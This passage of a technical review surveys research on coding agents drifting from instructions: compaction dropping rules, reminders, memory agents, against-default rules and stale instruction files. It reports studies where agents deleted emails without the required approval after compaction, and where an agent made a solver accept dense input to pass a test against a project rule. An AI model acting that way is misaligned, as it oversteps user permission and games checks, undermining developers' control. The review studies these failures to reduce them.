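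A violation may also contribute to the loss of a rule, rather than result from it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests that an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in the summary.

### What drifts in real coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of drift in real sessions, measured agents' manner of speaking, not their compliance with coding constraints. The researchers collected 57 long sessions from Claude Code and Codex, containing 169 compactions in total. They copied each session at several points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, so that the original session was undisturbed. A grading model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely they matched those of a typical assistant, which would normally disclaim having preferences. As a control,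 they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length.

In a test of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the meaningless text. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and didn't grow afterwards. Compaction hardly affected it (−0.03 points on average). Text from an unrelated session, or from the same session in shuffled order, produced a similar shift.

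Length doesn't easily explain these results, because the meaningless text was just as long, and compaction should have reduced the drift if a long context had caused it. Imitation fits better, since the models seem to pick up the register of whatever working session they receive. But the average size of the shift is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues used five different grading models, even the direction of the shift depended on the grader. Among newer models, the shift is large in Claude Opus 5 and almost absent in GPT-6.

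In a part of the study closer to a coding constraint, Ding and colleagues asked for a single shell command with no introduction and no formatting. After the real session, four older Anthropic models broke this instruction more often. Models from other companies mostly obeyed it, though some of their answers became much longer. Newer models often followed strict formats almost perfectly. So a change in an agent's tone is a poor sign that it has stopped following rules.

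### Putting the rule back after compaction

The simplest remedy is to store the rule outside the history and insert it word for word after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The insertion added about 47 tokens per compaction. The agents completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was in the original, uncompacted history, so they didn't become overcautious.

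Claude Code applies the same remedy when it rereads CLAUDE.md, but it reloads the whole file, which is 1,800 tokens in Anthropic's simulation. Chen's result is strong evidence that the violations in that experiment happened because the rule was missing from the context. But the agents had little reason to break a rule that was in the context, since they had no failing test to fix and could end the task by refusing the request.

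Wang and colleagues tested an agent whose task was in tension with its rule. The agent, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, reviewed a mailbox and suggested emails to delete, under the rule "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message telling it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. When that message also restated the rule, it did so in 13.

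The summary had kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent violated it in two of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). The main problem was therefore that the rule was missing from the summary. Restating it prevented more than half of the violations, but its absence can't explain the 13 that remained. In one published example, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Restating the rule to an agent with such a summary doesn't correct its goal, which still contradicts the rule.

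### Repeating the rule at intervals

Restating a rule every few turns should counteract dilution by keeping a copy near the end of the context. Gamage recommends doing so at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. The eight-rule policy in that study is roughly 200 tokens long, so repeating it every 7 turns would add only about 600 tokens to a 25-turn conversation.

None of the study's trials tested whether restating the rules restores compliance, although the abstract says it does. The reminder intervals also come from the "safe turn depth", so the first reminder would arrive after many of the violations it was meant to prevent. Repeating the sparse-matrix rule before each task that involves the solver would make more sense than repeating it after a fixed number of turns.

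### Reminders at the moment of decision

A harness can detect an event, such as the agent opening a solver file, and insert the relevant rule at that moment. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) explains why this might work better than leaving the rule in a document. It cites a benchmark in which models were much worse at acting on a standing constraint when the occasion arose than at recalling a stated fact, and did worse as the context grew. With a triggered reminder, the harness detects the occasion, so the model only has to apply the rule. The paper's triggers include file paths, names in the code, events and times.

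*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness called OpenDev that sends the model reminders as it works. After each step, eight detectors check the conversation for known problems, such as an agent that is about to finish with items left on its to-do list. If a detector finds one, the harness adds a short message just before the model's next decision. The developers found that these reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages, but they give no figures.

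For the solver, a 30-token reminder at each of twenty edits would add only 600 tokens, so the main difficulty is choosing the right triggers. *OPRD* (2026), which builds reminders from records of coding agents at work, keeps a candidate reminder only if the harness can detect its trigger without knowing the correct solution and can verify the requested behaviour. The reminder also mustn't reveal the solution or add a new requirement. If no candidate passes, the system sends no reminder.

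A reminder can also work for reasons unrelated to its content. Ding and colleagues inserted a 78-token exchange stating that the model was an AI assistant without preferences and demonstrating the desired output format. This brought most models back to a typical assistant's manner. On four other strict formats, it raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, but an exchange with the same structure and no message about the assistant's identity worked just as well. A trial of reminders for coding rules should therefore include some with irrelevant content, to separate the effect of restating the rule from the effect of interrupting the agent.

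### A separate memory process

Another approach gives the job of remembering to a second model. *Behavioral State Decay* summarises a July 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues in which a memory agent follows the main agent's work, records facts and failed attempts, and decides when to send a reminder. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main agent, the success rates were:

| Setup | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 command-line tasks) | τ²-Bench (278 customer-service tasks) |
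|---|---|---|
| No memory agent | 37.6% | 55.0% |
| All stored notes added to the context | 40.1% | 57.2% |
| A reminder every time | 43.8% | 60.1% |
| A reminder only when the memory agent judges it useful | 45.9% | 61.8% |

Adding the notes to the context achieved less than a third of the full gain on the command-line tasks, which suggests that it also matters which notes the agent sees and when. But selective reminders beat constant ones by only about two points on each benchmark, or roughly two tasks on a benchmark of 85 tasks. The figures also measure task completion, not how often agents obeyed constraints. Running a second model throughout the session takes more compute than the reminders themselves.

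Wang and colleagues tested a simpler memory process specifically for constraints. A small model reads each user message and adds any constraint to a list. After compaction, the harness attaches the list to the summary. The list contained over 90% of the constraints in all three types of session, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test offered two answers, so the starting figure is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The extra processing took at most 13 seconds for a 100,000-token history.

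This method reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a requirement in a source comment. Such a list also needs a way to remove rules the user has withdrawn. Otherwise, the harness would keep an outdated instruction alongside its replacement.

Storing more notes doesn't always help. *REM* (2026) tested coding agents that could reuse notes from earlier tasks. The notes helped models of medium ability but lowered the success rates of the strongest models by several points. They described how to solve problems, which a strong model may not need. A rule against dense matrices is different, because even a strong model can't work out on its own that the project forbids them.

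### Starting a fresh session

Clearing the conversation removes the accumulated text, the agent's earlier lapses and any superseded messages. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers let a coding agent run for tens of hours. With compaction alone, the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The researchers then reset the session every hour, telling the agent five minutes beforehand to update its memory files. This helped, but they measured activity rather than compliance with rules.

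The improvement after a reset isn't evidence for any one explanation over the others, because a reset changes everything in the conversation. Ding and colleagues found that in some models the shift in manner could appear within the first few dozen steps, so hourly resets wouldn't prevent it. A reset also doesn't remove a dense branch from the solver file, and any rule that exists only in the old conversation is lost unless the agent writes it down first.

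The immediate drawback of a fresh start is that the agent must reload the startup text, nearly 8,000 tokens in Anthropic's simulation, and reread whatever files it needs. Subagents can give part of a job a fresh start with less overhead, and in Claude Code most of them load CLAUDE.md. The built-in agents for exploring code and for planning skip it to save space. A plan that one of them writes could therefore include a dense conversion, which the main agent may then carry out as an agreed step.

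### Which losses more text can repair

Persistent text helps most clearly when a requirement would otherwise drop out of the context. Chen's 47 tokens of persistent text removed every violation that compaction had caused, and a rule in the main CLAUDE.md or the system prompt gets this protection automatically. It is reasonable, but less certain, to expect that repetition also helps when the requirement is still in the context but far from the decision. Reminders close to the decision improved task success in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but nobody seems to have measured how much they reduce violations in long coding sessions. Reminders are easy enough to add that they are worth trying without waiting for that evidence.

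Written requirements do less to stop a model from imitating a bad example, because the example is still in its context. The developer has to revert the dense branch and preferably continue in a new session. When a user changes a rule, editing the instruction file is better than announcing the change in the conversation, provided the harness then reloads the file and the old message disappears.

Repeating a rule is least likely to help when the agent has read it and overridden it. A developer can check for this by returning to the step just before the violation, adding the rule as the last message, and running that step ten times. If the violations mostly stop, the rule was missing or too far back in the context, and a reminder at that point is a good remedy. If they continue, further copies are unlikely to help. The developer can then make compliance easier, for instance by telling the agent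 where the calling code builds the matrix, or take the decision away from the model. Xu and colleagues did both for the robot arm, with tools for planning a clear route and a program that checked each route before the arm moved. The share of episodes without a collision rose from about 34% to 92%.

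## Which requirements are followed and which are not

An agent can receive the sparse-matrix rule in the same file and the same message as a rule such as "give variables descriptive names". It will probably follow the naming rule even if nobody writes it down. The sparse-matrix rule goes against what the agent tends to do when a test fails, so good placement alone may not be enough to make the agent follow it.

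### Rules that go against the model's defaults

Huang and colleagues measured this difference in the main part of their benchmark. They collected 642 rules, starting from instruction files in public GitHub projects, and placed 302 of them in 60 multi-turn coding tasks. Each task had 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, the project file, the user's messages, and the tool and skill descriptions. Twelve models did every task three times, and 256 rules received at least one verdict.

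To identify against-default rules, Huang and colleagues removed a rule and reran the task on nine model builds. They labelled the rule against-default if at least five of the nine builds acted against it.

All 12 models did worse on the against-default rules, by between 3.6 and 7.4 percentage points:

| Model | Compliance, all rules | Compliance, against-default rules | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
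| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |
| Average of 12 models | 77.8% | 72.0% | 5.8 |

The last column understates the effect, because "all rules" includes the against-default ones, which account for 52% of the verdicts. The average compliance rate for the remaining rules must be (77.8 − 0.52 × 72.0) / 0.48 ≈ 84%. So the agents broke roughly 28% of against-default rules and 16% of the others.

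The labels are less well supported than the procedure suggests, because only 44% of the against-default verdicts concern rules whose labels came from the reruns. For most of the others, the label came from the researchers' earlier judgement, and for 9% its origin is unknown.

A more serious weakness is that an AI judge, GPT-5.2, took part in 86.8% of the verdicts. Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge a sample again, and the two models agreed on 62.1% of the 116 cases in which both gave a clear answer, compared with about 55% expected by chance. A different judge could therefore shift the compliance rates in the table by many points, and the order of neighbouring models means little. The gap between the two groups of rules is more trustworthy, because every model also did worse on against-default rules in the 5,013 verdicts that came from programs alone, by 13.1 points on average.

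Compliance also varied with the subject of the rule. Agents followed numerical limits most often (82.6%) and rules about their output least often (70.9%). Output rules were the hardest group for 11 of the 12 models. In one example, two agents wrote an extra documentation file despite an explicit ban. In another, an agent replied in the language of the project's files, although a rule required a different language.

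These differences can easily be mistaken for effects of placement. Agents followed 79.1% of the rules in project files but only 54.5% of those in user messages. However, every rule that Huang and colleagues placed in a user message was against-default, while the other sources had a mixture. In their separate test of direct conflicts, user messages tied for first place. Comparing compliance by location therefore requires rules of equal difficulty in each location.

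### Rules in real projects

The rules in that benchmark came with tasks built to test them. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria and colleagues instead examined 621 versions of instruction files from public repositories, together with the commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made while each version was in force. They looked for instructions that were explicit (stated directly), actionable (describing something concrete the agent can do) and observable (leaving evidence in the files). "Run the linter" is explicit and actionable but not observable, because the finished files don't show whether the agent ran it.

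Most instructions dropped out before anyone could measure compliance:

| Stage | Instructions remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidate instructions in the files | 14,902 |
| Explicit | 10,324 |
| Also actionable | 8,726 |
| Also observable | 6,552 |
| With an acceptable checking script | 4,123 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 |

The mean compliance rate for the remaining 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and the other 8.3% in some.

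Part of this split could arise because many instructions had few relevant commits. The median was three, and about a quarter of instructions had just one, so those could only have a rate of 0% or 100%. But among the 819 instructions with at least five commits, Voria and colleagues still found 86.2% at one extreme or the other. If every instruction had an independent 60% chance of being followed at each commit, only about 9% would be at an extreme after five commits (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09).

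Errors in the checking scripts are harder to rule out. A language model wrote the scripts, and when a researcher inspected 94 of them, only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented the instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example in the instruction, such as a particular file name, as a literal requirement. A script with this fault can fail every commit, even if the agent follows the instruction. The scripts also read each changed file in full, so an old violation can count against an agent that only changed another part of the file. Scripts could also be too lenient, and 62.3% reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to check. Voria and colleagues filtered commits by file type to avoid such cases, but some probably got through.

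The two headline shares are therefore rough estimates. Voria and colleagues also had no comparison without the rule, so the agents would have done an unknown part of the 54.4% anyway. The instruction files come from a dataset first described in 2025, and the agents have changed since then.

Agents followed rules about implementation details more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2% on average). This was the only difference between kinds of instruction that held up when Voria and colleagues required more commits per instruction. Among the larger groups, agents followed rules about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, least often (34.0%), but only 50 of these rules had any relevant commits.

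If most rules are followed either nearly always or nearly never, a reviewer who checks three rules in a file and finds no violations still knows little about a fourth. Each important rule therefore needs its own check.

### What added requirements cost

Following requirements can also make an agent's work worse. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build the server side of a blogging application from an empty folder. All 80 tasks required the same 19 operations on articles, comments, user profiles and tags. The baseline tasks prescribed only a web framework. The others added one, two or three of these structural requirements: a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and a particular object-relational mapper (a library that translates between database tables and objects in the program).

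The agents received all of these requirements in the first prompt. Afterwards, 291 automatic checks, called assertions, tested how the finished server behaved, and separate programs checked whether the code had the required structure. The table shows the share of assertions that passed for three of the ten combinations of agent and model in the main results.

| Agent and model | No added requirement | One | Two | Three |
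|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent with GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

Eight combinations passed more than half of the assertions at the baseline. With all three requirements, they lost an average of 30 percentage points.

Dente and colleagues studied "constraint decay" by varying the number of requirements rather than the length of the session, so the term does not mean that agents gradually forgot their instructions. The agents mostly kept to the requirements. When Dente and colleagues gave a score of zero to every run that broke one, no average changed by more than 2.7 points. The agents' servers usually had the right structure but didn't work properly, often because a database query returned the wrong results or crashed.

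Session length may still have contributed. Agents given three requirements processed 3.1 million input tokens over a run, compared with 1.0 million at the baseline. The experiment can't separate the effect of the requirements' difficulty from the effect of the extra work they caused.

Which requirement the task added mattered at least as much as how many there were. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement:

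| Added requirement | Average change in assertions passed (points) |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 |
| SQLite database | −14.3 |
| Four-layer architecture | −9.1 |
| SQLAlchemy mapper (Python) | −1.5 |
| Sequelize mapper (JavaScript) | −0.6 |

Prescribing a mapper barely reduced performance, and GPT-5.2 did better with three requirements than with two. Dente and colleagues suggest that naming the library made it clearer to this model how to access the data. A requirement can therefore help the agent by settling an open question, but it can also reduce performance substantially if it commits the agent to a harder design.

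The models in this experiment are no longer current, but rules can also lower newer agents' performance. In Dhuri's study, the one-page rules file reduced Codex's score on hidden tests by a third, while the scores of the other three agents moved by less than 2.5 points. An evaluation of the sparse-matrix rule should therefore record both whether the solver stayed sparse-only and whether the agent fixed the test, because an agent that leaves the solver alone obeys the rule even if the test still fails.

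### Demands and prohibitions

Gamage concluded from the scripted debugging conversations that models gradually stop following prohibitions but keep following requirements. In the coding tasks of Huang and colleagues, however, agents failed 23.8% of the rules that demanded an action or set a minimum, and slightly fewer, 20.8%, of those that prohibited something or set a maximum. The first group accounted for 77% of all failures, mainly because those rules came up more than three times as often.

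Both results can be correct because the studies measured different things. Gamage tracked compliance as conversations grew longer, while Huang and colleagues pooled all their verdicts. If models comply with prohibitions more often than demands at first, but their compliance with prohibitions then falls further, average compliance over a whole session can be the same for both.

Averaging Gamage's published rates for the three demands and the five prohibitions also gives a mixed picture across the four models with separate results for each rule:

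| Model | Demands, turn 5 → turn 25 | Prohibitions, turn 5 → turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% → 100% | 95% → 71% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 82% → 78% | 92% → 79% |
| Nemotron 120B | 46% → 96% | 95% → 91% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Only Mistral Large 3 clearly fits the claim. Qwen 3.5 lost more compliance on prohibitions but ended up equally reliable on both kinds of rule, and Nemotron began by breaking the demands far more often. Among the prohibitions, the ban on bullet points caused most of the failures. Even at turn 25, Qwen 3.5 complied with each of the other four bans in at least 93% of reports. Most models have a strong tendency to put bullet points in long reports, and the ban required them to go against it every time.

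The strength of the habit seems to matter more than the grammatical form of the rule. All nine rules in Chen's compaction experiment were prohibitions, but violations of an arbitrary ban on non-English emails rose by 67 points after compaction, while violations of safety norms rose only slightly. In Dhuri's study, agents tried to cross a security boundary in only 5 of the 90 steps where a gate was in place to stop them, and a single agent made all five attempts. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about prohibitions that keep an agent from finishing its task.

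A developer can apply the method of Huang and colleagues on a small scale by running a typical task several times without the rule. If the agent never does what the rule prohibits, the rule may not be worth keeping in the file. If the agent does it in half of the runs, as might happen with the dense branch in the solver, compliance with the rule needs close monitoring.

One practical disadvantage of prohibitions is that compliance leaves no visible sign. Mistral Large 3 kept including the required incident number while it used forbidden bullet points in more and more of its reports. Some teams ask an agent to begin each reply with a fixed phrase to show that it is still reading its instructions, but the phrase can keep appearing long after the agent has started to break other rules.

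### Whether declarative wording helps

In *Declarative Constraints Over Imperative Instructions*, Phoenix argues for declarative rules over step-by-step ones because steps depend on assumptions about the project. In his main example, a prompt tells the agent to read `schema.ts`, find the User type there and add an email field. If someone has moved the type to `types.ts`, the second step fails and the remaining steps have nothing to work on. An agent told only that the User type must have an email field can search for the type and add the field.

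The argument is plausible, and Phoenix accepts that steps are better where order affects correctness, as when a database column must be filled before the database starts rejecting empty values. He also suggests combining the two forms, with binding constraints first and an optional procedure after. But he reports 90% success for declarative prompts and 70% for step-by-step ones without describing any test, so these figures are not evidence.

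No published experiment seems to have given coding agents the same constraint in both forms and counted violations. The few controlled comparisons of wording that exist test related questions.

The closest study, *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), compares several ways of writing a policy in an instruction file. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 complied 78.0% of the time when the policy was a direct instruction, 77.2% when the instruction came with a reason, and 64.2% when the wording was conditional. Conditional wording also did worse than direct wording in every other combination of harness and model where style made a significant difference. Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time regardless of style.

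Many step-by-step rules use similar conditional wording, including the earlier example that began "If a solver test fails because of a dense matrix". This slightly favours the declarative version, although a direct instruction can also prescribe steps. The result doesn't mean that rules for special situations are generally hard to follow. In the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, agents followed conditional rules (79.7%) slightly more often than plain commands and bans (76.0%), but these were different rules, not rewordings of the same one.

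Giving a reason for the instruction made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 5. Among other models, Claude Sonnet 5 did better without a reason and gpt-oss-120b did better with one. This weakens the case for explaining every rule, but it doesn't show whether explaining the sparse-matrix rule helps. A fair test of that would need tasks in which breaking the rule looks like an improvement.

Rewriting a policy as a prohibition lowered compliance in two of the combinations, but the negative wording may not be the cause. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested instructions that specify an exact count. One sentence with "avoid" reduced compliance by 20.5 points compared with a short positive instruction, while another with "avoid" had hardly any effect. Making a positive instruction longer lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving its key term towards the end lowered it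 by 18.2. These were not coding tasks, but the results make a short rule that names its subject early a reasonable choice, whether or not it contains "never".

The strength of the verb in a requirement affects compliance for some models but not others. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss complied 100% of the time with all seven verbs tested. Grok and DeepSeek mostly complied when the text said that an authority "expects" something, but much less when it said the authority "recommends" it. A recommendation is optional in ordinary English, so a model may reasonably use a dense matrix when a developer writes "prefer sparse matrices".

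### A vague rule rewritten

Suppose the project's instruction file contains this line:

> Be careful with memory in the solvers, and avoid dense matrices where possible.

A requirement to be "careful" and avoid dense matrices "where possible" fails all three tests that Voria and colleagues applied. It isn't explicit, because "careful" could refer to almost anything. It doesn't specify what the agent should do when a dense matrix turns up. And a reviewer can't tell from a file whether the agent complied, because "where possible" leaves the decision to the agent. Voria and colleagues advise against such qualifiers and recommend one concrete behaviour per rule.

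*AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules from records of coding agents that went wrong, has a useful list of what a rule should contain: when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions, what to do instead, and the point at which to apply it. Its template puts the condition and the ban first, however, and those are the two styles that did worse in the AGENTS.md experiment. The same content also fits into direct instructions. If the project uses SciPy, a Python library whose functions `toarray()` and `todense()` convert sparse matrices to dense form, the rule could read:

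> - Accept only sparse matrices in every function under `solvers/`, and raise a `TypeError` for dense ones.
> - Keep every matrix under `solvers/` sparse. Call `toarray()` and `todense()` only in `tests/`.
> - When a caller passes a dense matrix, change the caller.

The rule now specifies the folder, the permitted input and the one exception. The last line covers what the agent should do when the test fails, and it stays conditional because it applies only then. A reviewer can check the first line by passing a dense matrix to each solver and looking for the error, and most of the second by searching for the two function names. The search would miss a dense matrix that the agent builds by filling an array one number at a time, so the second line states the general requirement before it names the functions.

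## Keeping the specification short, current and worth its cost

The rewritten sparse-matrix rule applies to the `solvers` folder. If the team moves the solvers next year, the rule will refer to the wrong folder, and no error message will appear. By then the file will probably also contain more rules. Instruction files therefore need upkeep, which is worthwhile only if the files improve the agent's work.

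### Why instruction files grow

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled, peaking at 226% above the first version. Excluding mass rewrites, the average commit added 4.7 more instructions than it removed.

A minority of files raise these averages. The median file grew by only about 19%, and about a quarter of the repositories ended up with fewer instructions than they started with. But one file in ten finished with at least 131 instructions, compared with a median of 39.

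Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding a rule is easy while deleting one is risky. Adding a rule after an agent makes a mistake takes one line, but to delete it safely, someone has to know that the mistake won't come back. This is hard to test because rules overlap. Suppose one rule bans `toarray()` and another makes solvers reject dense matrices. Deleting either may change nothing, because the other still covers the problem, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both brings the mistake back. Checking for every such overlap would mean testing every subset of the rules, and 39 rules have 2³⁹ subsets, or about 550 billion. A person who remembers why the team added a rule can decide at once whether to delete it.

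If people gradually forget the reasons, they should delete old rules less often than new ones, and they do. In Chakrabarti's fitted model, the chance that someone deletes a rule at the a-th commit after its addition is

h(a) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a).

The chance that a commit removes a rule, h, is 5.8% at the first commit and 0.8% at the tenth. Multiplying the chances of surviving each commit, (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × …, gives 74.5%, so on this pattern about three quarters of rules stay until someone rewrites the whole file.

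Mass rewrites, which remove at least 75% of a file's instructions at once, accounted for 67% of all instruction removals. Files then started growing again. Of the instructions that people later restored, 60% were ones a rewrite had removed.

The evidence that forgetting causes the growth is indirect. Authors deleted their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people did, which fits this explanation, but people may also feel freer to delete their own text. Alternatively, bad rules may disappear early while good ones remain, but Chakrabarti tested a version of this idea and it fitted the data worse.

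It is also unclear whether a long file is harmful in itself. McMillan notes that no controlled comparison had tested the common advice to keep CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines. McMillan then found no effect of length on compliance with a single rule. The stronger reasons to keep a file short are that the agent has fewer rules to satisfy at once and people have fewer to update.

### Recording the reason for each rule

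If forgotten reasons are the problem, writing them down should help. Chakrabarti tested this with IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas or a fixed number of paragraphs. In each trial, one model, the maintainer, managed a set of instructions without seeing the two or three requirements that answers had to meet. In every round, a second model did a task under the current instructions, and a program checked its answer against some of the hidden requirements. The maintainer received only vague complaints, for example that the answer had the wrong number of sentences, and could then add or delete instructions. Each round had a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds.

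In one version of the experiment, the maintainer also wrote a comment beside each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it, a guess at the hidden requirement, and what evidence would prove the guess wrong. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the model doing the tasks could not.

After 51 rounds, the instruction sets with comments were 1.4% larger than the benchmark's own, while those without comments were 211.3% larger. Both met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments kept the sets short without changing compliance. The benchmark's own sets had only two or three instructions, so even the sets without comments had roughly six to nine, far fewer than a typical CLAUDE.md.

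What the comments contained also mattered. In a shorter experiment, comments from unrelated trials kept the sets just as short, but compliance fell by 5.1 percentage points, presumably because maintainers deleted rules they needed. Free-form notes lost nearly all the benefit of the structured comments, so a remark like "important for performance" is probably not enough. An entry for the sparse-matrix rule might read:

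```
Keep every matrix under solvers/ sparse.
  Added after: an agent made solve() accept dense input to pass a test.
  Reason: with a million unknowns, a dense matrix needs 8 TB.
  Delete if: no solver handles more than 10,000 unknowns.
```

The last line helps a later maintainer most, because it gives a condition for removing the rule. With 10,000 unknowns, a dense matrix takes 0.8 GB, which an ordinary computer can hold. These notes are for whoever edits the file, so they can be useful even if explaining a rule doesn't make the agent more likely to follow it.

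Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 instruction files from real repositories that their maintainers had later rewritten. One model reconstructed the reasons from the project history, and another used them to decide which rules to delete. Two judge models then scored how well an agent followed the instructions that applied to its tasks:

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
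|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement Chakrabarti reports compares the last row with the maintainers' rewrite. Compared with the unchanged file, the gain is only about two percentage points. The maintainers' rewrites lowered compliance by more than that, so drastically cutting a file without knowing why its rules exist looks like a bad idea.

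### Instructions that no longer match the code

A file can also go out of date without growing. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked for instruction files that still mention functions, files and other elements no longer in the code. They found at least one apparent case in 23.0% of 356 repositories. One of them checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that 32 were in fact out of date. The search also missed references that developers added after a file's first version, so 23% is a rough estimate.

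An outdated line can waste an agent's effort without affecting the result. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated lines from active projects and had agents fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. One line gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. Agents used that folder in 78 of 80 runs. They usually passed the command's output through a second program that shortened it, so the system reported success even though no tests had run. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with the outdated line, its first check of the fix ran no tests.

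The agents noticed the outdated command and recovered, and they fixed nearly every bug in all three versions. Sonnet needed about 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Removing the line didn't help, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests and again needed 7.8 calls. These differences are tentative because they aren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. No agent repaired the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, which the task hadn't asked for, so the next session would start with the same outdated command.

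The effect is worse when the outdated line is about how to write code. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. The file might ask for `print`, for example, while the code used a logging library. They covered 16 kinds of convention and tested each one both ways round, with the file's and the code's conventions swapped, so that a model's own preferences wouldn't favour the file or the code. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

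The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs, it rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' tendency to follow the file to the low priority of tool output, which is how the code reaches the model.

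Their remedy is to add one sentence to the developer's personal instruction file, which applies to every project. Under this instruction, when documentation and code disagree, the agent should "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and report each inconsistency. With the sentence added, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices and stopped rewriting it. In every run, they passed the tests and reported the conflicts, so the team could correct the documentation.

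This remedy could be harmful for a constraint like the sparse-matrix rule. In the experiment, the file was always the outdated source, so following the code was always right. But if an earlier session has added a dense branch to the solver, the code is wrong, and an agent that obeys the sentence will follow the code anyway. A safer version would divide the instruction file into descriptions of the project, where the code takes precedence, and requirements, where the file does. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it works only if people put each line in the right part.

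Teams can also look for outdated lines automatically. Treude and Baltes note that their search can run whenever someone changes the code. Ryan Lopopolo describes a more elaborate system at OpenAI in *Harness Engineering*, a company post from February 2026 that shares its title with the study of eleven coding agents mentioned earlier. His team replaced one large AGENTS.md, which he says "rots instantly", with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. Automatic checks look for missing links and outdated pages, and an agent regularly searches for documentation that no longer matches the code, then proposes corrections. He gives no figures on how well this works.

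### Whether instruction files help agents finish tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), the largest controlled comparison, found that instruction files had little effect on success. It tested four combinations of agent and model on real programming tasks, with and without these files. On 138 tasks from 12 repositories, files written by the projects' developers raised the average success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and raised costs by up to 19%. Model-generated files slightly lowered success on two sets of tasks, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 20% and 23%.

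The agents acted on what the files said. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more code, which helps explain the higher cost. Repository overviews, a common part of such files, didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to describe only minimal requirements.

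*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. However, the study had only 17 tasks, and Khatri calculated that it would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time.

Khatri found that when only a few tests failed, the agents had usually chosen a poor design or made an error in the logic. A file of project conventions can't give an agent the skill to avoid those mistakes, but it can provide facts that the agent would otherwise learn slowly. For example, when one project's file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7. The tasks also took less time, but there were only five of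 them.

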